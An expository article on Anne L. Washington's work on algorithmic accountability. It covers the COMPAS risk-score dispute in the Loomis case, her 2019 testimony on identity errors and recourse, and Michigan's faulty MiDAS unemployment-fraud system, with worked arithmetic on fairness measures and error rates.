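# Anne L. Washington's public commentary on algorithmic accountability and data science education

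## Washington's background and the Data & Society fellowship, to 2017

Anne L. Washington is a computer scientist and librarian who studies how institutions use data to make decisions about people. She has held a chair in technology policy at Duke University since 2025 and previously taught at George Mason University and New York University. She has testified to Congress about errors in financial software and written a book on the ethics of prediction, *Ethical Data Science* (2023).

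Much of this work belongs to a debate about algorithmic accountability, the demand that organisations answer for decisions that software makes or shapes, and that the people affected be able to question those decisions. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil described the problem in December 2017 at the National Academies' *Roundtable on Data Science Postsecondary Education* (2018). She said that countless organisations score people, who have no means of understanding the scores and often no way to appeal. One of her examples was the rating of teachers by their pupils' test scores.

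Software scores one person by counting what happened to many others. *Data Supply Chains* (Kneese, Rosenblat and boyd, 2014) retells a well-known case from shopping. Expectant mothers tended to buy cocoa butter, large purses and calcium pills, so the retailer Target sent baby advertisements to customers who bought such things. In an invented example, 1,000 customers buy all three and 800 turn out to be pregnant. The store then gives the next customer with the same basket an 80% chance of being pregnant, but that figure describes the earlier 1,000. If she has dry skin and needed a new handbag, the conclusion about her can be wrong even though the pattern is correct. The mistake does little harm when the store is only sending coupons, but a lender or a judge can read a score in the same way.

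Washington calls herself a public interest technologist. Public interest technology is technical work done for the public's benefit, or judged by it, rather than for a client or a market. In her 2019 testimony *The Future of Identity in Financial Services*, she described a growing movement of people who use scientific and technical skills in non-profits and the public sector. This describes where they work but doesn't establish that their work benefits the public, since a government office can build a harmful tool. In a later interview with Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, she emphasized power, saying that scholars in the field "seek to balance the scales".

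### From Apple to the Library of Congress

Washington studied computer science at Brown University while working in the university library. She says in Rutgers University's *Humans have been organizing the world's knowledge for millennia* that she has been thinking ever since about how to retrieve and manage large collections of digital information. She regards data science as a natural extension of that problem.

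Washington began her career at Apple. She then spent eight years in the financial technology group of a major international bank, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The bank was presumably Barclays Global Investors, which Data & Society's *Anne L. Washington* lists among her employers. She has described these years as a change of office cultures, from start-ups where people ate catered meals, played with toys and worked extraordinary hours to a long-established corporation where everyone had taken the same training course and carried the same day planner. Her job in the corporation's technology department was to bring scattered information together coherently. In George Mason University's *Bringing Big Data to Social Science* (2013), she says this work first made her curious about how people decide which information is important.

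She then took a master's degree in library science at Rutgers, with a thesis on natural language processing. After a professor mentioned in class that a recruiter from the Library of Congress was coming, Washington got a summer job there and stayed on as a full-time employee of the Library's Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. In all, she spent a decade in the legislative branch, where she helped build its information systems. Her doctorate, from the business school of The George Washington University, examined how people in Congress search for information. Duke University's *Anne L Washington* dates the degree to 2012.

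By 2013 Washington was an assistant professor at George Mason and was working on open government data, the records that public bodies release as files anyone can process. The National Science Foundation had given her and a colleague a grant to bring such files to people who study Congress. They planned to build a repository of text, video and audio in the first year, then hold workshops on it for computer scientists and social scientists in the second and third.

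Washington undertook the project because the available records shape what researchers study. Scholars of Congress wrote mostly about activity on the House and Senate floors because the Congressional Record and voting records cover it. "The data exist to ask those questions, so these are the questions people ask," she told George Mason University. Committee records, witness testimony and agency reports covered much of the rest of what government does, but there were too many for one researcher to get through without a computer.

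Her remark was about scholars, but it also applies to prediction. At the National Academies, O'Neil complained about police forces that send officers to neighbourhoods with many past arrests, although arrest data are not crime data. An arrest requires both an offence and an officer nearby. A program trained on arrest records will partly learn where the police already were, even if every record is accurate.

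### A change of mind

Washington told the Sanford School of Public Policy that she at first thought the algorithmic accountability movement "a distraction". A conversation at a privacy event changed her view. Her peers had all had positive, if not seamless, experiences with the technology, and she had not. She realised that she could contribute by finding out "when and how these tools malfunction, for whom, and why".

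Washington names neither the tools nor the event in the interview, so her story is not evidence about any particular system. Her inference from it is still a good one, as a hypothetical example shows. If a tool fails for 5% of its users at random, ten colleagues who compare notes have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of finding no failure among them. If the failures instead all fall on one group that makes up a quarter of users, the tool fails for one in five members of that group and for nobody else. Ten colleagues from outside the group would then find no failures, and a colleague from the group might be the only person in the room with one to report. The overall failure rate is 5% in both cases, and the experts' good experiences reveal very little about which users the tool fails.

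She gave a practical reason for taking the issue seriously. After "observing utterly divergent experiences", she said, she knew that it "could stall widespread adoption". This suggests she wanted the technology to spread, and in the same interview she says that as a computer scientist she believes in innovation. Her reasoning may be too hopeful, because a product that works for 95% of its customers can sell very well while failing the other 5%, especially if they have little money or few alternatives. When failures are rare and affect the same people each time, they are much less likely to stall adoption, so the case for accountability has to rest on what an organisation owes to people it has misjudged. Washington made both arguments to Congress in 2019.

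### The 2014 workshop on data supply chains

In January 2014 President Barack Obama asked the White House counsellor John Podesta to review how "big data", collections too large and varied for conventional analysis, affected people's lives, government, business and privacy. The review drew on three public events at universities, the second of which took place in New York on 17 March. NYU School of Law's *"Big Data" discussion features experts from NYU and the White House* (2014) lists the hosts as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the law school's Information Law Institute and Data & Society, a research institute that danah boyd had just founded. A full-day workshop preceded the public session, according to the White House's *More Big (Data) Ideas* (2014). Its themes included algorithmic accountability and the prediction of human behaviour, according to Data & Society's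 *The Social, Cultural & Ethical Dimensions of "Big Data"* (2014). Washington led the afternoon session on data supply chains, according to her 2019 testimony.

Kneese and colleagues wrote the briefing paper for that session. They use "data supply chain" to mean what emerges when data moves between people and organisations. One of their cases shows how responsibility weakens along such a chain. A father whose teenage daughter had died in a car accident received an advertisement from the office supplier OfficeMax with the words "daughter killed in car crash" on the envelope. OfficeMax blamed an outside company that provided the mailing list. Kneese and colleagues think the information most likely came from public death records or from an insurer. Each organisation could say that it had done its ordinary job, whether that was recording a death, compiling a list or posting advertisements.

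Kneese and colleagues point out at the start that data supply chains differ from those of manufacturers because data can be copied. A manufacturer can recall a faulty part, but a firm that sells a record usually keeps a copy of it. If a data broker sells a record containing an error to five companies, and each of them sells it to five more, there are 31 copies. If the person concerned finds the broker and persuades it to correct its copy, 30 wrong copies are still in use, and she may have no idea who holds them. Removing names from the files gives less protection than one might expect, since the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney had estimated that postcode, birthday and gender could be enough to identify up to 87% of Americans.

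Kneese and colleagues asked the participants who should fix the error, the broker who first collected the information or a company further down the chain. They also asked whether the supply-chain metaphor worked. Washington evidently found it useful. She used it again before Congress in 2019, with the correction that data moves in circles and mistakes get worse as it goes. Her 2023 book follows a "prediction supply chain" from data collection to the action that someone takes on a result.

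### The fellowship and "Data Science Reasoning"

Washington was affiliated with Data & Society from 2014, and in May 2016 Data & Society (2016) named her as one of the fellows who would start that September. Fellows worked alongside others and had a duty to the public. For the following year's class, Data & Society wanted fellows in its New York office one or two days a week for ten months, and it discouraged applicants who hoped for a year of independent research. The other fellows in Washington's class included Ravi Shroff, a mathematician who studied how city governments could use simple statistical models, and Rebecca Wexler, a recent law graduate. Wexler planned to work with The Legal Aid Society on motions to force the disclosure of source code for forensic software.

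Washington's own project, "Data Science Reasoning", aimed to introduce critical thinking into data science in the workplace and the classroom, particularly for the public sector, civil society and non-profits, according to a copy of her projects page, *Upcoming and Current* (2022). She explained some of the thinking behind it in an interview from the fellowship year, the Centre for Public Impact's *Unlocking the secrets of the digital library*: "Many concerns about artificial intelligence are really public policy concerns that involve technology innovation." If that is right, legislators, officials and voters ought to settle those concerns, and few of them have any training in statistics or code.

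In the same interview she mentioned a new five-year grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) to study how data scientists reuse open data. An NSF abstract fits this description but names no investigator. The project it describes combines her two interests at the time. It follows open data along a supply chain from suppliers to consumers, and it includes outreach to professionals without a technical education who could still contribute to data projects.

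She presented the fellowship work on 14 June 2017. Data & Society's *Databite No. 101* (2017) lists her with Shroff, who spoke on criminal justice and child welfare, and the data scientist Suchana Seth, who asked how to decide what is fair in machine learning. According to Data & Society's summary of Washington's talk, *Data Science Reasoning* (2017), she discussed the risks of efficiency and optimisation, and the lack of a common language between technology experts and policymakers. She argued that overcoming jargon would make both groups more productive and create new alliances between them.

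To optimise is to choose whatever makes a measured quantity as large or as small as possible, and the danger lies in the choice of quantity. A benefits office, for example, might optimise the number of claims it closes each day. Software that rejected every complicated claim on sight would do very well by that measure. Whoever chose the measure has therefore made a policy decision about how to treat complicated claims, perhaps without noticing. Washington raised a similar concern in her 2019 testimony, writing that artificial intelligence brings gains in productivity and precision but can also obscure policies and make bureaucracy worse.

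Officials can object to the choice of measure only if someone explains, in words they understand, that there was a choice. Jargon gets in the way even when the words look familiar. At the National Academies, the statistician Victoria Stodden observed that introductory statistics courses define "bias" narrowly, in a way that may not carry over to wider discussions. In those courses an estimate is unbiased if it is right on average, so a statistician could truthfully tell a committee that an estimate is unbiased and leave its members thinking that it treats everyone fairly. Washington admitted to using jargon herself. "We use a secret language in academia sometimes," she told the Centre for Public Impact, and then explained two of her own terms, "technology management" and "informatics".

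A common language helps people who want to understand each other, but some of the trouble that O'Neil described comes from secrecy. Organisations that score people often define success in secret, and a better vocabulary will not make a company reveal a formula it refuses to show. Wexler's motions for source code were meant to overcome such refusals. But a defence lawyer who wins such a motion receives pages of code and still has to explain to a judge what is wrong with them. That takes the skill Washington came to call "data science reasoning", which means arguing about a prediction from the way the software computed it, in terms that non-specialists can follow. Washington soon applied it to the scores that criminal courts use.

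## Disputing a risk score in court, 2018–2019

The court case Washington analysed began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in February 2013. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The state's Department of Corrections then prepared a report on him for the judge, with risk scores attached. A risk score uses data about other people to estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as commit another crime.

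The scores came from COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, which the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The judge nevertheless gave them as one reason for ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

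### The Wisconsin ruling

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, his lawyer, Michael Rosenberg (2015), argued that using the scores had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Loomis could not challenge the scores' scientific validity because Northpointe kept its formula as a trade secret. The scores also described groups of offenders, although he had a right to an individual sentence, and they took gender into account.

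The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, including a count of 12 past arrests, and he could have pointed out any mistake in them or offered other evidence that the scores were wrong. The justices also reasoned that a group statistic could help a judge who weighed it with other facts about the individual. They held that taking gender into account made the predictions more accurate, although the two sides disagreed on how COMPAS did so. Loomis thought gender counted as a risk factor in itself, while the state said the software only compared him with other men.

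The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community. It also required reports to carry written cautions about the secret formula, the reliance on group data, possible racial disparities and the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin. These limits are hard to apply because a judge could still consider the score when deciding on community supervision, and for someone in Loomis's position the alternative was prison.

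The sentencing judge said later that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. According to Rosenberg, the court of appeals had concluded that he did rely on COMPAS. Nobody can check a judge's account of what he would have done, so the ruling gave defendants little protection against a score that had changed their sentence without the judge saying so.

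Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but was troubled by how little the court understood. She wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked, and "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court had refused it over her dissent.

### Washington's objection

Washington, by then at New York University, discussed the case at a technology policy conference at the University of Colorado Law School on 11 February 2018. Her slides appear in one file with those of another panellist, Ellen Goodman, under the title *Algorithmic Accountability* (2018). Washington asked in her slides, "Can you argue with an algorithm?" She quoted a principle from an earlier Wisconsin case, that nobody is better placed than the defendant to refute, supplement or explain a presentence report. She asked what happens to that principle when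 software produces part of the report.

She answered that the defendant can't do any of those things without comparative data. The slides show a dozen scores and then replace one with a question mark. A court that handles many cases can see how a new score compares with the others, while a defendant sees only his own. Washington called this "an interpretive advantage". She proposed that courts verify the scores with test data and make that data open to prove they had done so.

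She developed the argument in the article *How to Argue with an Algorithm* (2019). Duke University's page dates the article to October 2017, but a February 2019 notice lists it as accepted for publication. In it, she objects that the Wisconsin court considered only the data that went into COMPAS and ignored the procedure that turned the data into a score. She thinks the procedure matters just as much.

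Suppose, for example, that a man's answers add up to 30 points and the software ranks him against a comparison group. If 65% of the group have fewer points, he is in the seventh decile and scores 7, which COMPAS labels medium risk. In a group with shorter criminal records, 85% might have fewer points, and he would score 9, which is high risk. In either case, he could check every answer and find no mistake. Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not even know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

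Mistakes in the data are also a problem. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, an attempt to infer parts of the COMPAS formula from public data, suggests that officials may often miscompute the scores, so the Wisconsin court's advice to check the answers has some value. But if Loomis had found 12 past arrests listed when he had only 10, he would still have needed to know how much weight COMPAS gave to arrests to tell whether the mistake mattered.

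According to its abstract, the article offers courts several lines of argument. Three come from the academic debate about COMPAS: how to define fairness mathematically, whether people can interpret the model, and which population the software compares a person with. Washington adds a fourth, in which lawyers ask how the organisation that uses the score bought the software, put it into use and trained its staff. She considers that organisation best placed to justify how one person's assessment fits a tool designed for its administrative needs. She argues that people cannot work out how the software ranked them unless they know why it put them in a certain group and what criteria control the ranking.

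Without seeing any code, a lawyer in Loomis's case could have asked why the department was using COMPAS before anyone had completed a validation study on Wisconsin offenders, and who had told the judge how to read the bar charts. In April 2019 the Wisconsin State Public Defender recommended Washington's article to lawyers in *How to argue with the COMPAS Algorithm*, saying she had "done the hard work for you". So defence lawyers thought they could use the article, which is some evidence that non-specialists could follow her terms, though it doesn't show that her arguments persuaded a judge.

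### Two correct answers about Broward County

The academic debate that Washington drew on began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. ProPublica had obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives results for 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. It counts a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest as reoffending.

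The two most important measures here are the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged as likely to reoffend, and predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who did reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
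| Reoffenders the score missed | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high score, and white reoffenders were far more likely than Black ones to get a low score. According to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Northpointe emphasised the last row, which it considered a better measure of bias. Black and white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended at roughly the same rate.

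Both sides could cite correct figures because the measures have different denominators. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have reoffending rates of 50% and 30%, and in both groups a score flags 60% of the reoffenders and has a predictive value of 60%. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is therefore 40%, or 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend.

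In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the score correctly flags 180 of them. Since a flag is equally reliable in both groups, the score must have flagged 300 people in total, 120 of them wrongly. But 700 people in this group do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is only about 17%. The score catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, yet people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group.

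The general relation is short. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders the score catches, and *v* its predictive value, then:

false positive rate = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *c* and *v* fixed, the result depends only on *p*. Equal false positive rates then require equal reoffending rates or a score whose flags are never wrong. Flagging 280 people in the second group who would not reoffend, instead of 120, would raise that group's false positive rate to 40%, but the score's predictive value for the group would drop to 39%, so most of its flags there would be wrong. In her slides, Washington cites a related proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues under the heading "Fairness requires interpretation". Getting rid of the software would not help, because the mathematical limit also applies to human decision-makers, as The Washington Post (2016)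 pointed out.

In Broward County, unlike in the example, COMPAS flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72%) than of white ones (52%). This widened the gap in false positive rates beyond what the difference in reoffending alone would have produced. The reoffending rates are also arrest rates, so O'Neil's warning that arrest data are not crime data applies here too. A predictive value calculated from the same arrests can't show how much of the difference between the groups comes from policing.

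ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the two-year file included too many reoffenders, which put the overall reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false positive rates count only people who did not reoffend and barely changed after the correction. The error has a larger effect on predictive value, the developer's preferred measure. If COMPAS flagged the same share of the remaining reoffenders, its overall predictive value would fall from 61% to about 52%, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

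Washington counted nearly 230 publications that had cited the dispute or used ProPublica's data by the end of 2017. This supports her case for open data, since outsiders could find an error in the file and recalculate the results, while Loomis had no such file for Wisconsin.

### Arguing without the formula

A defendant can make some of these arguments while the formula stays secret. ProPublica needed only scores and public records to calculate its error rates. But these rates describe groups, so a judge cannot tell from a false positive rate of 45% whether a particular defendant was misclassified. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of ProPublica's analysis, which was published seven weeks before the ruling, and responded by adding a caution about race to the report.

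Defendants can argue about weights and comparison groups only if someone discloses them. Washington suggested turning to the purchaser, but an agency may be unable to give the defendant an explanation even if it owes one. Goodman presented the results of 43 open records requests to public agencies in 23 states about six prediction programs. Twenty-five agencies provided nothing or said they had no relevant documents, six did not respond, and five sent confidentiality agreements with the vendor. Six sent some documents, mostly training materials, and one supplied everything except the code. Goodman found that vendors gave governments very little documentation and that governments did not insist on more.

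If a department can't explain a score, a lawyer could argue that it shouldn't put the score in front of a judge. This seems to be the most useful form of Washington's proposal, because it doesn't depend on seeing the formula. The argument would still have faced obstacles in Wisconsin, where Loomis had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on an improper factor, and where the rules for testing scientific evidence at trial did not apply at sentencing. A court would have to shift the burden of proof before the department's failure to explain the score could count against it.

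Secrecy may not be worth protecting. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model with four variables (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of past arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. A defendant could check a formula like that by hand. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a reply to Northpointe's representatives, suggests abandoning secret models where they offer no clear benefit and misunderstanding them can do serious harm.

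Full disclosure would not settle which fairness measure should apply. *Algorithmic Fairness* endorses the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's view that this is a normative choice, and the arithmetic supports her, since it shows only that the measures can't all be satisfied at once. Huq (2019) would judge criminal justice algorithms by their long-term effects on racial stratification instead of by abstract definitions of fairness. Washington did not claim that analysis would settle the choice either, and wrote on one of her slides that analytics does not provide "an answer".

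People debating the choice in public can still narrow it by considering what happens to those who are flagged. If a flag sends someone to prison, a wrong one does serious harm, and there is a strong case for giving priority to the false positive rate. If it only brings an offer of drug treatment or help finding a job, missing someone who needs help may be the worse mistake. Washington separates these uses in her slides, pairing risk assessment with the question "Who is likely to commit crime?" and needs assessment with "Who needs help to succeed?" A judge deciding one defendant's case is badly placed to make that choice for a whole state. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that such policy choices are made when the software is bought, and Washington's questions about the organisation also lead back to that purchase. Wisconsin had already chosen COMPAS for the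 whole state by the time Loomis saw his bar charts.

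## Automated errors and the right to dispute them, 2019–2020

On 12 September 2019 Washington was one of five witnesses at a hearing on digital identity held by the House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. The chairman, Bill Foster, was mainly worried about impostors, who had stolen an estimated $15 billion from American consumers online the year before. Washington spoke about honest customers whom computers had mistaken for somebody else, a different problem from that of Eric Loomis, who knew that the scores in his report were about him.

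She argued that errors are certain once a system handles millions of people, and that organisations tend to believe their computers over anyone who complains. People therefore need recourse, a procedure for disputing an automated decision and getting it corrected.

### Errors at scale

Washington asked the task force to consider a firm with 10 million clients and an AI system that works 99% of the time. The system would fail 100,000 clients, who might be unable to get emergency credit, a mortgage or the money to start a small business. She said that much of the technology came from marketing, where a mistake means a useless advertisement, but that in finance a mistake does more harm and is "ongoing".

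The firm is hypothetical, and she counts each client once. Suppose it makes ten decisions a year about each client. If every decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 956,000 clients will experience at least one error. If the errors come from something fixed about the client, such as sharing a name with a debtor, the same 100,000 people will be misjudged all ten times. The firm could advertise 99% accuracy in both cases. In a remark quoted in NYU Steinhardt's *The Ethics of Facial Recognition Technology*, Washington later complained that governments get a technology that works 95% of the time and "think it's solved".

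The real cases in her testimony are of the second kind. Jennifer Norris of Boston repeatedly came close to losing her job, which required a driving licence, because she could not settle a dispute about her identity. A Maryland teacher gave up her profession because it required regular recertification, and bad data turned up each time.

For 18 years, the novelist Lisa S. Davis was mixed up with another New Yorker who had the same name and date of birth. They got each other's post, and the novelist was told to plead guilty to traffic violations that were not hers. The two women were of different races and lived in neighbourhoods that the police treated differently. Washington called the other woman a "data double". In her written testimony, Washington follows the scholar Evelyn Ruppert, who had used the term for the digital traces that stand for a person. At the hearing, Washington used it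 for another person with the same identifiers.

### The birthday problem

Washington used a standard puzzle to explain why such coincidences are unsurprising. In a room of 23 people, there is a slightly better than even chance that two share a birthday, because 23 people make 253 pairs. The second person has a 364/365 chance of having a different birthday from the first, the third has a 363/365 chance of differing from both, and so on down to 343/365 for the last. Multiplying these fractions gives a 49.3% chance that nobody matches, and so a 50.7% chance that somebody does.

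She introduced the puzzle by asking how likely "you" are to meet someone with the same birthday, which is a different question from whether any two people in a group share one. In a group of 23, each person belongs to only 22 of the 253 pairs, so her own chance of a match is 1 − (364/365)^22, or about 6%. It would take 253 other people to raise it above one half. Representative Denver Riggleman unintentionally tested this when he asked who else in the room was born on 17 March and found that nobody was. Washington had guessed that fewer than 75 people were present, in which case he had less than one chance in five of finding a match. His result doesn't undermine her argument, which depends only on some pair matching.

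Another witness, Jeremy Grant of the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, said he was one of hundreds of Jeremy Grants in the country. If there are 300 of them, born on random days over 60 years, there is about an 87% chance that at least two share a full date of birth. The chance that the witness himself shares his birth date with another Jeremy Grant is only about 1.4%.

Washington called collisions "mathematically certain". That is strictly true only when there are more people than possible combinations of identifiers, but a company with millions of clients is practically certain to have some customers in Lisa Davis's position and can plan for them. Most of its customers will never have the problem. The risk falls mainly on people with common names, and it is higher in communities where many families share a few surnames.

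This is one reason to take seriously her request for identifiers that respect the naming practices of different religions and cultures, including names in non-Latin characters. Careless handling of names can also make one person look like two. If a bank and a credit agency spell a customer's Arabic name differently in English, each record may show only part of his credit history.

### Recourse and who should provide it

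Lisa Davis had papers identifying her, but officials trusted the computer and assumed she was lying. Norris got her record corrected only after going to her congressman and a local news station. Washington reminded the members that each of them employed someone to handle such casework. When Foster asked why identity problems fall hardest on people who are not wealthy, Washington answered that without a standard procedure, people who feel powerless will probably not figure out how to dispute a decision.

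She thought a dispute process would also improve the technology. Engineers want to know about mistakes, she wrote, but businesses have no financial incentive to fix small ones, and a policy would give engineers the leverage to spend time on them. Her answer to Foster implies a weakness in this idea. If confident people file most of the complaints, engineers will mostly hear about errors that affect them. An organisation would also have to look for mistakes among customers who never complained.

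Fraud is another difficulty. Amy Walraven, who had worked on fraud at JPMorgan Chase, described criminals who combine a real Social Security number with an invented name and date of birth. They can answer every security question because they made up the answers, and they already exploit the protections for victims of identity theft. They could easily abuse a complaints process that took everyone's word. In her written testimony, Washington called for procedures to assert people's lived experience "over the authority of the numbers". At the hearing, she said that experience must "balance" the authority of data, a position that is easier to defend because it leaves room for checking both.

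She expected a debate over who should make organisations offer recourse. Some would want regulation, and she thought it logical to extend the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets Americans dispute mistakes in their credit reports. Others would prefer self-monitoring, which would leave room for technologies whose future was hard to predict. She thought neither got "to the heart of the issue", which was that organisations need an internal data policy that matches their values with their business model. Since business models differ, she left the choice of policy to management.

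This is partly right, since even if a law requires a company to answer complaints, someone there still needs the time and authority to trace a wrong record to its source. But she had just said that businesses have no financial reason to fix small errors, and managers who are free to choose their own policy may choose a cheap one. Regulation could supply the missing incentive, so it looks more necessary than she allowed.

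Washington wanted government to set data standards, and wrote that governments often forget that their greatest power is "mandating data infrastructure". Her model was the 2014 DATA Act, which gave federal agencies a stable data structure that made later analysis and correction possible. If companies had to keep records in a common format, an investigator could trace a mistake from one firm to the next, which would help someone with 30 wrong copies of her record in circulation.

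### What the other witnesses proposed

The other proposals were mostly about proving who a customer is. Valerie Abend of the consultancy Accenture described banks that use biometrics and customers' behaviour to decide within moments whether to approve a payment. Grant wanted government agencies to vouch for people online. Someone opening a bank account from home, for instance, could use a phone app to ask the motor vehicle department to confirm her details.

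Andre Boysen of the Canadian company SecureKey described a system that lets Canadians reach government services through their bank login. People use their bank accounts every week, so they remember the password, and they report problems at once because they fear for their money. By his figures, the government spent $970 million on authentication from 2004 to 2012 and roughly $200 million from 2012 to 2018, so average annual spending fell by nearly three-quarters. In May 2019 SecureKey and the major Canadian banks added an identity-proofing service designed so that the bank doesn't learn where a customer's data goes and the recipient doesn't learn which bank sent it. Boysen also credited Canada's privacy rules, because people "have somewhere to go" when something goes wrong. He acknowledged that the scheme was easier to organise in a country with few banks.

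Each approach leaves some people out or creates a new risk. A bank login doesn't help people without a bank account, and Grant said that only 87% of adults have a driving licence. Representative Barry Loudermilk told the hearing about identical twins whose mother had given them the same full name. Foster concluded that there was no alternative to some form of advanced biometrics, at least for citizens who wanted a secure identity. Grant was wary of new central databases because fingerprints can't be changed and hackers had already stolen images of his from the federal personnel office.

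Lisa Davis could prove who she was, but someone else's traffic violations were on her record, so even a perfect login would not have solved her problem. Washington points out in her written testimony that financial data moves between institutions without the customer's involvement, so the customer has no chance to say that a record isn't hers. A fingerprint check at the bank would help only if the police had also taken a fingerprint with the traffic ticket. Government validation could do more if every record carried the validated identifier, which would be close to the identity standards Washington herself requested.

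### Michigan's fraud system

Washington's example of an automated system without recourse was MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using in 2013 to detect benefit fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The state initially reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

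*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results of the final, larger review. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that also involved an investigator, for a total of about 44,000 wrong findings. The predictive value of a fraud finding was about 15% for the computer alone and 56% with an investigator. The two sets of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the investigators helped. These figures also don't give a false positive rate, which would require the number of honest claimants whom MiDAS did not flag.

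In most of the reversed cases, according to the Talent Investment Agency, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the agency had misread wages that employers reported by the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. If the agency spreads her wages evenly over all 13 weeks, she appears to have earned $500 in every week she claimed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that also point to a fault in importing data, because of which the system often generated accusations from incomplete information.

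The distinction between a mistake and fraud mattered because state law set penalties of 400%, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The agency also seized wages and tax refunds. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes claimants who lost their homes or went bankrupt.

Washington said that MiDAS accused people "without recourse", but Michigan did have an appeals process, which Grant Bauserman used. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested online before the deadline. The hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. The agency did not declare its findings void until September 2015, and it later returned his money. Appeals resolved 4,955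 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total, while 62,784 went unappealed. The state later reversed roughly 70% of those. The right to appeal protected very few of the people who needed it, which supports Washington's worry about those who never work out how to complain.

Having a person review each case would not have been enough either, since 44% of the findings in cases that went to an investigator were also wrong. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, lets people contest certain decisions that software makes entirely on its own. A similar rule in Michigan might not have covered the cases that an investigator handled.

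Bauserman and others sued. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants had to file within six months of first losing property, which reduced the number who could be paid. In 2022 it ruled that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists. Two dissenting justices said only the legislature could create such a remedy. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Carr puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, an average of less than $7,000 each before legal fees.

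Workers soon sued the agency over a similar failure, accusing it of ordering them to repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests and appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). Ferguson (2025) reported in *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* that a judge approved a $55 million settlement in May 2025. If an agency can collect the money while an appeal is pending, a claimant who is in the right may lose a home before anyone reads the appeal.

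### Interlocking decisions in the pandemic

In 2020 Washington turned to harm that can occur when every system follows its rules. She and Lauren Rhue, an information systems scholar at the University of Maryland, wrote *Interlocking Decision Systems and Disparity*, a position statement for a Future of Privacy Forum workshop. Washington and Rhue (2020) borrow the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", in which small failures spread through closely connected systems and become a disaster. They base their argument on the case of Jason Hargrove, a Detroit bus driver who posted a video about his working conditions in March 2020 and died within weeks.

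Covid-19 tests were scarce that month, and priority went to people who were older, had travelled abroad or could verify contact with a confirmed case. Each rule was reasonable, but a bus driver below retirement age who had not been abroad could qualify only by verifying contact, and he had no power to ask his passengers about their health. The last rule also depended on the others, since a passenger who could not get a test could not become a confirmed case.

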